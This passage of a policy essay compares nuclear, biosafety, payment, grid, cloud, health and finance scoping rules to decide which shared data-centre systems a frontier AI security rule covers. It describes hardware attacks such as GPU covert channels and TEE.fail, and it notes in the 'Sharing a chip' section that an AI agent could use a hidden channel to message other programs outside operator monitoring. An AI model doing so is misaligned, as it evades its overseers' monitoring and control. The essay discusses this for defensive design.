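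Suppose a research centre has a reactor, a waste store, a workshop and a canteen inside one fence. The reactor's fuel goes through the full accounting procedure. The canteen needs no nuclear accounts, but it appears on the map and an inspector may enter it. A frontier AI rule could copy this by placing heavy duties on the machines that hold model weights and requiring only a description of the rest of the campus.

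The obvious weakness is that the country itself draws the boundary. A dispute of this kind arose even before INFCIRC/540. In 1992 and 1993, inspectors asked to see two places near North Korea's Yongbyon nuclear centre where they suspected the country had hidden waste. North Korea refused, saying these were military sites with no nuclear role, and then announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

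Article 7 covers a milder conflict, where a country accepts the inspection but wants to keep something from view. The country can ask for *managed access* to protect information useful for making weapons, meet safety or security requirements, or guard commercial secrets. For example, a fuel company might cover a control panel while the inspector takes dust samples from the floor. The agency must still be able to do what it needs to get credible assurance that nothing is hidden.

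### Select agents: the registered room

The US rules for *select agents* have the smallest boundary of the four. Select agents are the viruses, bacteria and toxins that could do the most harm if they escaped or were stolen. Under 42 CFR Part 73, a university or company needs a certificate to hold them. Each certificate covers particular agents and activities at one location, which can be "a room, a building, or a group of buildings". A university might register two rooms in its biology building, leaving the teaching laboratory down the corridor out of scope. Cleaners and repair workers without federal approval may enter the registered rooms only under escort.

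Besides walls, the regulations rely on a broad definition of access. A person has access to an agent if they have it or could get hold of it, so someone with a key to the freezer counts even if they never open it. The regulations also require controls on outside connections to the computer systems that manage the rooms' security. The server that runs the door locks is a supporting system, in the sense used for tracing, even if it is in another building.

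The rules set no minimum quantity for viruses and bacteria, since anyone with a viable sample can grow more. Toxins don't reproduce, and the rules exempt small amounts of them, such as up to 1,000 milligrams of ricin. That limit applies to each principal investigator, the scientist in charge of a project, not to the whole university. Ten investigators in one building could therefore together hold 10 grams without registering. Regulators were also concerned that one buyer could build up a stock through many small orders. Since 2012, anyone who supplies an exempt amount has had to check that the recipient has a legitimate need for it.

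The best-known failures happened outside the registered rooms. In 2014, staff clearing out a cold storage room on the National Institutes of Health campus in Maryland found vials of smallpox virus from the 1950s. Only two laboratories in the world are supposed to have any. A year later, the Pentagon disclosed that Dugway Proving Ground, an army laboratory in Utah, had been sending out live anthrax for over a decade. Staff there believed they had killed the spores with radiation, so they shipped them as harmless material to laboratories that did not need to register. More than 80 laboratories received live spores. Better locks would not have prevented either failure, because nobody knew the smallpox was there and the test for declaring anthrax samples harmless was inadequate.

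### What survives when the asset can be copied

These comparisons work best for chips, because chips stay where they are installed and inspectors can count them. Chips also come from very few suppliers. Belfield notes that each type of dual-use nuclear equipment on the international control list has 6 to 59 manufacturers, while many steps in the AI supply chain have one to three.

The Seveso sum would therefore suit a rule on computing capacity. Suppose the threshold were 10^20 operations per second at 16 bits, which is about 101,000 H100s or 44,400 B200s. A campus with 60,000 H100s and 20,000 B200s is below the threshold for each type, but the fractions add up to more than 1 (60,000/101,000 + 20,000/44,400 ≈ 1.04), so the rule would apply. Counting total operations gives the same answer, but adding fractions also works when the thresholds are in different units, such as chips and megawatts.

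**Quantity.** Adding up quantities makes no sense for model weights, because a thief who has one copy gains nothing from a second, whereas two tonnes of chlorine can poison more people than one. An exemption for 2% of a cluster could leave out a rack that holds the entire model. Pathogens are a closer comparison because they too can multiply from a single sample, so the select-agent rules set no minimum quantity for them. The other half of the 2% rule is more useful. It tests whether a small stock could set off an accident elsewhere, and a similar test for AI would be whether a small system could expose, alter or release the weights.

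**Accounting.** Material balance can detect the theft of plutonium because theft reduces the stock. If a developer has 1,000 copies of its weights and an intruder makes another, the next count still finds 1,000. A register of copies therefore can't show that nothing has been stolen. It is still worth having because it identifies the machines to protect, and a search for unregistered copies could find the digital equivalent of the smallpox vials. But operators would do better to borrow the idea of drawing the boundary where they can measure what crosses it. For weights, that means monitoring outgoing data, because copying doesn't change the stock inside.

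Seveso's establishment, the IAEA's site and the registered room are all physical places, but an administrator in another country can control a training cluster more completely than a technician standing beside it. A rule that followed the IAEA's wording too closely would therefore miss a remote identity service. A regulator could still include essential services, as the IAEA does, if it dropped the condition that they be co-located. It could also use OSHA's test of connection, as long as the test depends on what the connection allows someone to do. Otherwise the test would repeat the mistake with the pellet conveyor.

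Physical distance still matters for some kinds of sabotage. A fire in a neighbour's battery room can stop a training run even if no cable connects the two businesses, and the Rouen fire shows the risk of a regulator considering only one of two neighbouring sites. Fire safety rules and a duty to share information about hazards would deal with most of this risk, so it doesn't justify putting the neighbour under the full set of AI security duties.

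The same chemical can have different thresholds depending on how a company keeps it. The Expert Group's example is o-xylene, a flammable solvent, which has a lower threshold of 5,000 tonnes at room temperature but only 10 tonnes above its boiling point. That is a precedent for treating encrypted backups more lightly than weights loaded into a working server. But as Dugway shows, lighter treatment is only safe if the asset really is in the condition its owner claims. Someone should have to test that claim, and retest it when the systems change.

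Managed access probably transfers with the fewest changes. An inspector could count the developer's racks, follow its cables and check its doors while the bank's equipment in the next row stays covered, but she couldn't see what a chip is computing. Belfield describes one proposal for addressing this, in which an auditor sends cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that doesn't answer in time may be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor learns only whether the chip is in use, which protects the other tenants' secrets. On a commercial cloud, though, most of the chips that fail to answer will be busy with legitimate work, so the auditor would also need a reliable list of who was using which machines.

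## How payment, electricity, health and finance rules divide shared systems

Chemical and nuclear rules start from a place and a stock of material. Shops, utilities, universities and banks have a problem closer to a frontier developer's. They must protect information, or keep a service running, on computers that also do other work, often in a cloud they don't own. Five sets of rules define which of those computers they cover.

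### Payment cards: in scope until isolated

Businesses that handle card payments follow the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS), a private standard that card companies and banks enforce on their customers. The current version, 4.0.1, is the PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024). A system can come into scope in three ways:

- It stores, processes or transmits card data, such as the card number or PIN.
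- It has unrestricted connectivity to a system that does.
- It could affect the security of card data in some other way.

The last test is the broadest. It covers people and processes as well as login servers, badge readers, security cameras, the software that divides one machine into several virtual ones, and web servers that only redirect shoppers to a payment page.

If a company has not separated its card systems from the rest of its network, the payment card rules cover the whole network. To exclude a machine, the company must isolate it so well that it couldn't affect the security of card data "even if that component was compromised". An assessor must therefore assume that an attacker already controls the machine and ask where the attacker could go next. In terms of the tracing procedure for AI, no path of arrows may lead from that machine to the card data.

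Suppose a supermarket chain has 3,000 computers, of which 200 handle card payments and 50 provide logins, updates and security for those 200. All 3,000 are in scope if they share one open network, but only 250 are if the chain isolates the other 2,750. The standard doesn't require this, but assessing 250 machines costs much less than assessing 3,000.

The chain then has to keep testing the isolation. At least once a year, and after any change to the separating controls, testers must try to break through from the out-of-scope side. They can be company employees but must be organisationally independent. Service providers have to run the test every six months because, according to the PCI Security Standards Council, their networks are larger and change more often, and one provider can give an attacker a way into many other companies. Every company must also confirm its scope once a year by identifying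 all locations and flows of card data, including backup sites, and the outside assessor checks the result.

A storage company that holds only encrypted card data for its customers, and can't obtain the keys, can leave that data out of its own scope, but it still has to control who gets into the storage. Encrypted data in the same environment as its key stays in scope.

Many attackers have reached payment card systems through networks that the victim had deemed isolated, according to the PCI Security Standards Council, though its standard gives no figures or names. The best-known possible example is the American retailer Target. In late 2013, attackers stole about 40 million card numbers from Target using credentials taken from a refrigeration contractor, which had access to the retailer's systems for billing and project management. Assessors had certified Target under the card standard that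 September. Target has not published the assessment, so outsiders can't tell whether the assessors missed the contractor's connection or examined it and judged the isolation good enough. Staff of a US Senate committee concluded in 2014 that Target appeared not to have isolated its most sensitive systems properly.

An early edition of the PCI Security Standards Council's *Guidance PCI DSS Scoping and Segmentation* warns companies not to leave a system unprotected just because it is out of scope. If a company spends its whole security budget on in-scope systems, mistakes about which systems are in scope become more dangerous.

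### Electricity: the 15-minute test

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes compulsory security standards for the power grid, called the Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), a US government agency, approves them. NERC's *CIP Definitions* (2024), a final draft that sets new definitions beside the ones then in force, gives the basic test. A device is in scope if its loss or misuse would, within 15 minutes, harm equipment that the grid needs to run reliably. The test disregards redundancy, so having a spare doesn't take a device out of scope.

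A server that controls circuit breakers passes this test, but a payroll server is covered only if it shares a protected network with a device that passes. Utilities group the qualifying devices into systems and rate each system high, medium or low according to the damage it could do.

Sharing a control system between generating units can raise its rating. Under CIP-002, the standard that assigns ratings, a power station's control system is rated medium if it could disrupt at least 1,500 megawatts of generation within 15 minutes. If a station has two 800-megawatt units, each with its own control system, neither system reaches the threshold. If one system controls both units, it can disrupt 1,600 megawatts and is rated medium.

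An electric utility draws an "electronic security perimeter", a logical border with controlled crossings, around the systems on a network. Everything else inside the perimeter takes the rating of the highest-rated system. A printer that shares a perimeter with a high-rated control system must therefore meet the requirements for a high rating. Inspectors don't have to debate what the printer can do, and the utility has a good reason to move it outside the perimeter.

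**Shared hosts.** The scheme worked well enough while each device did one job, but it became awkward once utilities began running virtual machines with different ratings on one server. Alrich (2015), a consultant who has followed the CIP standards for years, inferred from NERC's guidance that a server has to meet the requirements for any virtual machine that could run on it. If a high-rated virtual machine could move to a server, that server counts as high even before the machine moves there. In a pool of 20 servers with one high-rated virtual machine that can run on any of them, all 20 would be high. If the utility restricts that machine to two servers, only those two would be.

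In March 2026, FERC's *Virtualization Reliability Standards* (2026), Order No. 919, approved a new category called "Shared Cyber Infrastructure". In NERC's final draft, the category covers a server and the software that divides its resources if the server hosts part of a grid system alongside virtual machines that have a different rating or are unrelated to the grid. The same principle applies to shared storage. NERC's *Technical Rationale* (2022) describes the shared equipment as a separate class of hardware that can run virtual machines with different ratings. The host now has its own duties, and each virtual machine keeps its own status.

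A virtual machine that shares a processor or memory with any part of a grid system counts as a protected asset, even if it is used only for unrelated work such as booking meeting rooms. The definitions also cover "management interfaces", including any subsystem that gives access to a server independently of its processor and operating system. This includes the baseboard management controller, the small extra computer that the Foundation for American Innovation worries about in AI clusters.

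The new standards are approved but do not bind utilities until 2028. The order took effect on May 26, 2026, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Approves Virtualization CIP Reliability Standards and Definitions* (2026), and utilities can choose to comply early, six, 12 or 18 months after that date. So there is no evidence yet of how well the shared category works.

**Exceptions.** Some equipment can't meet some requirements. Utilities gave satellite clocks and the control panels for electronic doors as examples. Until now, a utility needed approval to use a substitute measure. Under the new standards, it can decide for itself that a system can't comply and choose its own substitute. FERC accepted this because the approval process was slow, but objected that it and NERC would know only about the exceptions that auditors happened to find. It ordered NERC to write criteria for exceptions,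 collect a report on each one and publish only yearly totals for the commission, with nothing about individual utilities.

**Clouds.** The CIP standards still determine what they cover by starting with devices, and a utility that rents cloud capacity can't tell which devices it is using. FERC declined to deal with clouds in Order No. 919. NERC's drafters have proposed new standards based on "BES Cyber Services and Systems" (BES stands for bulk electric system). Alrich, in *Back to the "Definitions Wars"?*, complains that the draft defines neither "cyber service" nor "system". He recalls that an earlier edition left "programmable" undefined, and that utilities and auditors argued for years over its meaning without settling it officially. He doesn't expect a vote on the cloud standards before early 2027, or utilities to be following them before 2030.

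The standards also cover information that would help an attacker, such as maps of the control network. A boundary around devices does little to protect this information. In 2018 a utility later identified as Pacific Gas and Electric accepted a $2.7 million penalty after a contractor copied its data to the contractor's own network, outside the perimeters around the utility's devices. More than 30,000 records about the utility's equipment, including network addresses, were open to the internet for 70 days.

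### US government cloud: "likely" instead of "could"

FedRAMP is the US government's programme for checking the security of cloud services that federal agencies use. For years it assessed whatever was inside an "authorization boundary", the set of components that an official approves to operate as one system. But an agency using a cloud service must also draw an authorization boundary around its own system, which always includes things the cloud provider doesn't run. FedRAMP's *RFC-0005 Minimum Assessment Scope Standard* argued that using one term for both caused confusion, and proposed replacing all the earlier guidance.

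The binding version, FedRAMP's *Minimum Assessment Scope* (2026), requires a provider to include every resource likely to handle federal customers' data or affect its confidentiality, integrity or availability. The test became compulsory in July 2026 for new certifications under FedRAMP's newer process, 20x. From January 2027 it applies to new certifications under the older process and to all existing ones, which must comply by their first independent assessment after that date.

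If a provider relies on another company's service that passes the test, it must document how and why it uses that service and what limits the harm if the service fails. Different resources can carry different security categories, so a billing tool doesn't have to take the rating of the database beside it, although it would inside a NERC perimeter. Metadata, such as who opened a file and when, counts only if it passes the same test. The provider can describe other products in a supplement but must mark them as uncertified.

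The card standard requires a company to show that an excluded machine couldn't affect the data. FedRAMP's rule covers only machines "likely" to affect the data, so a provider can exclude one that might do so through an improbable chain of events. FedRAMP wants to spare providers from reviewing components that don't matter to security. This is a reasonable trade-off for most government data, since a provider with 50,000 components could spend years ruling out every conceivable problem.

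In the Storm-0558 intrusion, a key from Microsoft's consumer identity system opened government email. A provider in Microsoft's position that applied the "likely" test in good faith would probably have left that system out of scope. The card standard's "could" test might not have done better, because few testers would try a key that everyone believes can't work.

### Health data: the hybrid entity

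The US health privacy rules under HIPAA, a 1996 law, apply to health insurers, most doctors and hospitals, and the clearing houses that process their claims. By default the rules cover the whole organisation, so a university that runs a clinic would have to follow them even in its law school. The rules therefore let it become a *hybrid entity*, which Network for Public Health Law's *HIPAA Privacy Rule* (2020) describes as a single legal entity that does both covered and other work and designates its "health care components".

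Bricker Graydon's *HIPAA Privacy Regulations* explains that the original version of the idea, from December 2000, covered only organisations that mainly did something other than health care. Under the current definition, a mixture of health care and other work is enough.

eCFR's *Organizational requirements* sets out the conditions in section 164.105 of the regulations. An organisation that designates no components stays wholly covered. One that does must include every part that the rules would cover if it were a separate company, as well as internal departments that handle health records on the clinic's behalf, such as central IT. So the university can leave out its law school, but not the administrators who run the clinic's database.

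The components may not then pass health information to another department if the law would forbid passing it to a separate company, and they must protect electronic records from colleagues in other departments as strictly as they would from a separate company. A clerk who works in the clinic in the morning and the admissions office in the afternoon may not use a patient's diagnosis to help decide on an application. The university as a whole remains responsible if a component breaks the rules, and it must keep a record of the designation for six years after it was last in effect.

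The regulations also let separate companies under common ownership designate themselves as one covered entity, so a hospital group with ten subsidiaries doesn't need ten sets of paperwork.

The University of Massachusetts Amherst designated its student health service as a covered component but wrongly left out several other units, including its Center for Language, Speech, and Hearing. In 2013 malware infected a workstation at the centre that held the records of 1,670 people. The workstation had no firewall, and the centre had not adopted the policies that the rules require. The university settled with the government for $650,000 in 2016.

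This is the clearest case of a mis-scoped system among the failures described so far, because investigators could compare the university's list with what it should have contained. There were few victims, but the designation process would not have caught the mistake sooner, since the university drew up the list itself and no regulator had to approve it.

### Finance: supervising the supplier

Banking rules long dealt with outsourcing by making each bank responsible for its suppliers. But a small bank has little influence over Amazon, and no single bank can see how many of its rivals depend on the same service. The United Kingdom and the European Union now supervise some of these suppliers directly.

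In July 2026 the British Treasury designated the relevant subsidiaries of Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle as its first four "critical third parties". The Bank of England, its Prudential Regulation Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority have overseen them since July 13, according to the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026). The government's announcement, *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers* (2026), leaves room for more designations. Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties* reports that a parliamentary committee had asked the Treasury to designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of 2026, but the list so far includes cloud providers and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic.

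Designation puts only part of a company under financial supervision. The detailed resilience rules apply to the "systemic services" it provides to the UK financial sector, according to Katten's *HM Treasury designates four critical third parties to the UK financial system*. They don't cover Microsoft's game consoles, or the cloud service it sells to a retailer unless banks depend on the same service. The provider must also map the people, technology, sites and suppliers that each systemic service needs, which can include infrastructure that the retailer also uses.

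Under the EU's equivalent, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), European regulators designated 19 critical providers on November 18, 2025, and Katten still counted 19 after the British announcement. National Technology News' *AWS, Google, Microsoft and others considered 'critical' tech providers to financial sector* lists Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, IBM, Bloomberg and Orange among them. Some of the 19 are data centre operators, according to TLT's *EU regulators designate critical ICT third-party providers under DORA*, so the EU supervises some companies that run data centres as well as companies that rent space in them.

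To identify these companies, the regulators first collected the registers of technology contracts that DORA requires every bank and insurer to keep, according to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025). They then applied the four criteria in Morgan Lewis' *DORA* (2025): how much disruption the provider's failure would cause, how important its financial customers are, how far those customers rely on it for critical functions, and how hard it would be to replace.

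An outage at Amazon Web Services in October 2025 shows why the regulators wanted a boundary based on services. It began in Virginia but left customers of several British banks unable to access their accounts. A rule limited to data centres in Britain would not have covered it. The designated company is Amazon's Luxembourg subsidiary, so British regulators may still have to find out how much they can demand of it when a fault occurs in machines that an American affiliate runs.

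### Which features suit frontier AI

The card and health rules cover a mixed system until somebody shows that its parts are separate. This default is worth copying because uncertainty then counts against the company that could resolve it. But a retailer on a shared cloud does not control the network, as a supermarket running its own would. If a frontier rule copied the card standard exactly, the retailer might have to apply frontier-level security to its stock database because the provider's identity service was weak. The default should therefore bind the provider and the developer, who would have to show that the weights are safe even if an attacker controls every other tenant's machines.

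Penetration tests would also carry over to frontier AI rules, but passing one would mean less. A tester with two weeks and ordinary tools can show fairly well what a criminal gang could do to a supermarket's network, but much less about what an intelligence agency could do to reach frontier model weights. FedRAMP's "likely" test has the same weakness, because an intelligence agency may choose a route that most attackers would be unlikely to use. A rule that used either test would have to specify the type of attacker, as RAND's security levels do.

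The consequences of a mistake also differ. After a theft of card numbers, banks cancel the cards and issue new ones, but nobody can cancel a stolen model. The card industry can therefore tolerate a boundary that sometimes fails, but its failure rate would be a poor target for frontier AI.

A regulator could take from the electricity rules the principle that a host needs the protection required for anything that can run on it. Anthropic treats its compute as one shared resource. If its scheduling software can place a frontier model on any of 500 servers, all 500 should meet the standard before the first copy arrives. If Anthropic limits the model to 50 of them, lighter requirements can apply to the other 450, provided the limit is hard to override. The rule on shared processors and memory also makes sense for AI chips, because a breakout from one virtual machine to another starts in the hardware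 they share.

The 15-minute test would be a mistake for rules against theft. Stolen weights may do no harm for months, so the test would leave out a server that stores model weights. NERC's draft definitions also exclude a virtual machine that exists only as a dormant file. That is sensible for the grid, because a machine that isn't running can't trip a circuit breaker, but a model checkpoint is also a dormant file and is worth stealing in that state. A time limit might still help with loss of control, by identifying the monitors and shutdown controls that have to work within minutes.

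Encryption can exclude fewer providers from AI safety rules than from payment card rules. A provider that stores encrypted backups of model weights without the key resembles a company that stores encrypted card data it can't read. But accelerators need decrypted weights to run the model, so a provider that runs it usually can't claim to hold only unreadable data.

A frontier rule will need exceptions too. For example, operators can't inspect the fast networks between accelerators, so they would need an exception from any requirement to monitor all internal traffic. FERC lets the operator choose a substitute and requires it to report having done so, which seems like the right approach here.

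The hybrid entity would fit Google and SpaceX well. Each could designate the parts that train, hold or run frontier models, along with the internal departments that administer them, and leave out its maps or rocket business. The Massachusetts case suggests that each company should also have to list any excluded parts that have AI hardware or administrators and explain why it excluded them, because inspectors can check only the omissions that are recorded.

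AI safety rules could adopt DORA's registers almost unchanged. A developer knows which companies it rents from, and could report each host, landlord and site once a year. DORA's criteria for designating providers would not work, because they measure how many important customers would suffer if a provider stopped operating. A new GPU cloud whose only customer is an AI developer would score close to zero, even if its machines held a complete copy of that developer's best model.

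## Dividing a shared data centre into security zones

If a bank's servers share a campus with a frontier model, they can stay out of scope only if nobody could use them to reach the model. An operator can arrange this by putting the model and everything that controls it in a security zone with a physical or network boundary, then removing any means of controlling them from outside the zone.

The tracing procedure explains why this shrinks the scope. If every protected asset is inside a zone and no arrow runs into the zone from outside, tracing never leaves it. (For loss of control the arrows run outwards from the agent, so the operator has to cut those too.)

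In the earlier example of a cloud with 100,000 servers, 2,000 machines hold a frontier model and 100 run services that everyone shares. If any server could take over the identity service, all 100,000 are in scope. If the provider instead installs 20 new machines to run separate identity, update and management services for the frontier cluster, and disconnects the cluster from the shared ones, only 2,020 machines are in scope.

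A zone also needs a way in so that engineers can load software and customers can send questions. The rules cover the gateway at each crossing, and each gateway must be simple enough to test.

### From a shared chip to a separate building

An operator can separate a frontier developer from other customers in six main ways. The second column is only a rough guide, because a careless operator can undo any of these separations.

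| Separation | Whom or what it mainly stops | What the tenants still share | Cost in flexibility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Software isolation on one machine | Curious customers and amateurs who use known methods | Processor, memory and everything below | Almost none |
| Dedicated machines | A customer who breaks out of a rented slice of a machine | Network, storage, management plane | The provider can't rent out idle parts of a machine |
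| Separate network | An intruder who spreads from another tenant's machines | Management plane, building, staff | Moving a machine between tenants may mean recabling it |
| Separate management plane | A thief with a provider-wide administrator's account or key | Building, power, repair staff, the provider's source code | A second operations team, and capacity that no longer moves freely |
| Separate hall | Another tenant's technician, or a visitor with a badge | Power, cooling, loading dock | The developer has to rent by the hall |
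| Separate building | A break-in next door, and most fires | Grid connection, outer fence, often the landlord | Years of construction, and spare space that nobody else can use |

A developer doesn't have to adopt these measures in order, and a strong measure doesn't make up for a missing weaker one. For example, a separate building protects well against burglars, but if its machines check logins with the provider's ordinary identity service, anyone who steals the right administrator's password can still access them. A hall with its own identity service might be safer.

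### Sharing a chip

Nvidia has two main ways to run several programs on one GPU at once. *Performance Isolation for Inference Processes in Edge GPU Systems* (2026) describes Multi-Process Service, which combines the programs' work in software, and Multi-Instance GPU, which divides the chip's processors and memory into hardware partitions. Cloud providers use partitions when the programs belong to customers who don't trust one another.

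Partitions can still leak information between tenants. *PAGE404* (Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh, 2026) tested the GH200, an Nvidia module that joins an ordinary processor to a GPU, and found that tenants in separate partitions still shared some of the hardware and driver software that manages memory. Two cooperating programs could use this to send each other hidden messages at about 8,500 bits per second. A program acting alone could often tell which language model its neighbour was running, with around 90% accuracy or more. It could also estimate the length of the text the model was processing to within about five tokens (short pieces of text) on average.

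Nvidia told Nazaraliyev and colleagues that it doesn't consider this a security issue, because the leak is coarse and untrusted tenants don't share the module's fast internal link. The researchers reply that their attacks don't need the tenants to share that link.

Nvidia's position is reasonable for theft of weights, because sending a 2-terabyte model at 8,500 bits per second would take about 60 years, and the sending program would already have to be inside the developer's partition. But sending a 256-bit encryption key would take only a few hundredths of a second. A hidden channel also matters for loss of control, since an AI agent could use one to pass messages to another program on the chip without using any network the operator monitors.

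In January 2024 the security firm Trail of Bits disclosed that programs on some GPUs from AMD, Apple, Qualcomm and Imagination could read data that another program had left in the chip's memory, enough to reconstruct a chatbot's answers. Guo and Tomlinson list leftover data among the threats to shared AI data centres. They also cite research in which an attacker sabotaged a model on a GPU by repeatedly accessing memory cells near those that stored it. The attack made the model much less accurate and did not require reading its weights.

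A rule could avoid most of these problems at little cost by requiring frontier models to run on machines not shared with other customers. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a 2-terabyte model fills at least 25 of them, and its developer has little reason to rent part of one. Sharing saves money mainly on small models. A regulator would have to decide whether a small model with dangerous capabilities also needs its own machine, and I think it does.

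### What confidential computing can and can't do

Confidential computing is meant to protect a model from the provider as well as from other tenants. The hardware encrypts data whenever it leaves a protected area and lets the developer verify which software is running there. An administrator who controls the rest of the server should be unable to read the weights. If this worked perfectly, a rule about theft could leave out much of the provider's management plane.

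Current products fall short of that. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft for the most demanding level of protection, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) point out that Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend on a protected area in the server's ordinary processor to isolate memory and verify code. They add that commercial products don't claim to stop physical attacks. They also describe a gap that lets an intruder get data out by combining several permitted operations that are each harmless alone.

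The exclusion of physical attacks is a serious gap on a shared site, where another company's technicians may be able to open the server. In October 2025, academic researchers published an attack called TEE.fail, which used equipment costing less than $1,000 to read traffic between a server's processor and its memory. They extracted secret keys from Intel's and AMD's protected areas and showed that an attacker could use such keys to fake the proof that an Nvidia GPU was running in its protected mode. Intel and AMD do not promise that their products will prevent physical attacks of this kind.

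Confidential computing also does little against sabotage, because whoever controls the server can still switch it off. It's a good reason to lighten some duties on a provider's remote administrators, but not to exempt people with physical access to the machines.

### Dedicated machines and separate networks

A dedicated server has usually had earlier users, who may have left changes on it. In 2019 the security firm Eclypsium rented a whole server from IBM's cloud and made a harmless change to the firmware of its baseboard management controller, a small extra computer used to control the server remotely. Eclypsium returned the server, and when it later rented the same one again, the change was still there. IBM responded by reinstalling the controllers' firmware before passing servers to new customers.

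Renting the whole machine can make this attack easier, because the customer may get direct access to hardware that the provider's software would otherwise hide. Guo, Chandramouli and colleagues (2024) recommend cleaning a machine between jobs by resetting its GPUs, rebooting it and checking its firmware, in *High-Performance Computing Security*, a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). They acknowledge that operators have to balance this against keeping the machines busy. Frequent cleaning could take up a noticeable amount of computing time at a company like Anthropic, which moves machines between different kinds of work.

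The same guide recommends several physically separate networks, including one that only administrators can use to control the machines. Each network connects only the machines that need it, and an intruder on one can't automatically reach the others. A provider can get some of the same benefit by dividing one physical network in software, and can then reassign a machine in minutes. But anyone who takes over the network's control software can undo the division just as quickly.

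The four zones that Guo and Tomlinson use for AI data centres come from this guide. They separate functions, such as storage and management, but a frontier AI rule needs zones that separate tenants. A bank and an AI developer could use the same four zones, so an attacker who controlled the shared management zone could reach both.

The supercomputer guide also warns that, depending on configuration, full administrator rights on one computing node may give full rights on every system in all four zones. According to the guide, administrators of the computing machines also generally control the storage attached to them. An operator who copied the diagram without changing those permissions would have very little separation between the zones.

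AWS, Amazon's cloud business, has published instructions for building all four zones inside its cloud. A customer who follows them gets its own management zone, but AWS's management plane still runs underneath it. Customers can use zones to keep out their own careless staff, but only the provider can separate a customer from the provider's other systems.

### Duplicating the management plane

Cloud providers already build separate management planes when customer demand is strong enough. In January 2026, AWS opened its European Sovereign Cloud in Brandenburg, Germany, mainly for governments and regulated businesses that don't want to depend on systems or staff outside the European Union. AWS says this cloud is physically and logically separate from the rest of its cloud, has its own login and billing systems, and is operated only by EU residents.

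An earlier example is GovCloud, a separate cloud that AWS has run for US government work since 2011. Customers need separate credentials to use it. In 2014, AWS opened a region for top-secret data with no connection to the internet, under a CIA contract reportedly worth $600 million over ten years.

These examples show that a large provider can separate a customer from its shared identity and management services, but the cost is less clear. AWS plans to invest €7.8 billion in the European Sovereign Cloud by 2040, but duplicating the management plane is probably a small part of that total. Anthropic spends a similar amount on compute in about six months, so a frontier developer could probably afford its share of a separate management plane at a large provider. A small GPU cloud with one operations team might find it much harder.

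Customers also lose some choice. The European cloud opened with about 90 services, while AWS's ordinary cloud has more than 200. Spare machines in one can't easily serve a customer of the other. That would matter to a developer who rents extra capacity at short notice, but much less to one with a contract for a whole site.

The separation also isn't complete, because AWS writes the software for both clouds. Someone who secretly altered the source code could affect both, so the machines that build that software would be in scope, like the build machine in the tracing example. AWS says its European staff have independent access to a copy of the source code, which should let them keep the service running if the parent company cuts them off. But having that access wouldn't remove a flaw already in the copy.

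Someone also has to test the separation, since Microsoft believed its consumer and business identity systems were separate until the Storm-0558 intrusion. A sovereign cloud is itself shared by many customers. If a provider built one for frontier models and then let ordinary businesses rent space in it, those businesses would be back inside the boundary.

### Separate halls and buildings

A hall with its own locked door protects against attacks that require physical access to a machine, such as TEE.fail. Data centres that rent space to many companies often use a locked metal cage around each customer's racks instead, which is cheaper. A cage keeps an honest technician from opening the wrong server, but it does little to stop a spy who has ten minutes and a tool that reaches through the mesh.

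The cost of a separate hall depends on how closely its size matches the developer's needs. A 10-megawatt hall can power about 7,800 H100s, so a developer who wants 3,000 but has to take the whole hall must pay for the remaining space or persuade the provider to leave it empty.

A separate building adds protection against fire and against listening devices in the next room, but it can still depend on neighbouring buildings. In March 2021, fire destroyed one of the French company OVHcloud's four data centres in Strasbourg and damaged a second. The other two escaped the fire but went offline because the company cut power to the whole site. A second building on the same campus may protect against theft little better than a well-built hall does. Its protection against sabotage may depend heavily on where its power comes from.

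### The draft SL5 standard

The most detailed zoning plan for frontier AI comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025 and named after the top level of RAND's security scale. Thiergart and colleagues published version 0.1 of its standard, a preliminary draft, in March 2026. The standard is meant to protect against a state operation comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed, though according to the draft they don't necessarily endorse all of it.

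The plan has three main layers:

- A **Red Zone** is a physical area where people or machines may handle protected information. Its walls, floor and ceiling form a continuous barrier, following the construction rules that US intelligence agencies use for secret work. It has shielding against radio signals, double-door entrances that admit people under control, and no wireless devices.
- The **SL5 Network** connects the machines in Red Zones and has no connection to any outside network. It can link several sites through encrypted lines, with two encryption devices from different suppliers on each link.
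- A **Weight Enclave** is a smaller network inside the SL5 Network for machines with direct access to the weights. It runs only software that the organisation has tested and signed. Each enclave has to stay within one facility.

A **Black Zone** is an area with no network path to protected information. It can be in the same building as a Red Zone, so the draft doesn't require a dedicated building. The bank could keep its servers across the corridor, but they couldn't use the same identity service as the model's servers, because that would create a network path between them. In effect, the provider would have to duplicate its management plane inside the Red Zone.

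Red Zones can also extend well beyond the data centre, because any system with network access to protected information has to be in one, including researchers' workstations. An office in San Francisco where staff use the SL5 Network would need the same kind of construction as the machine hall, and only people in the draft's highest staff tier could enter without an escort.

Within the network, training and any other work that reads the weights have to happen inside the enclaves. AI models can run research experiments outside the enclaves, in confined environments where code doesn't need full human review. This is a useful compromise, because requiring signed code everywhere would slow research enormously.

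The draft suits a developer that uses its best model mainly for internal research, which is the case Thiergart and colleagues have most in mind. It doesn't suit a model on sale to the public, because the SL5 Network can't contain anything publicly accessible, so customers couldn't send questions to a model running there. A developer who wanted to sell the model would have to put copies on a less protected network, and there would then be copies worth stealing outside the strongest zone.

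Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether an enclave needs its own rack, room or building, and how far to isolate power, cooling and fire suppression that separate Red Zones share. Both choices determine the size of the boundary. The same isolation question arises when a Red Zone shares these systems with a Black Zone in the same building. Guo and Tomlinson mention attacks by tenants through power and heat, and the Strasbourg fire shows that an accident next door can shut down undamaged machines. I would treat shared power and cooling as supporting systems in a rule about sabotage. I would leave them out of a rule that is only about theft, unless their control systems connect to the cluster's network.

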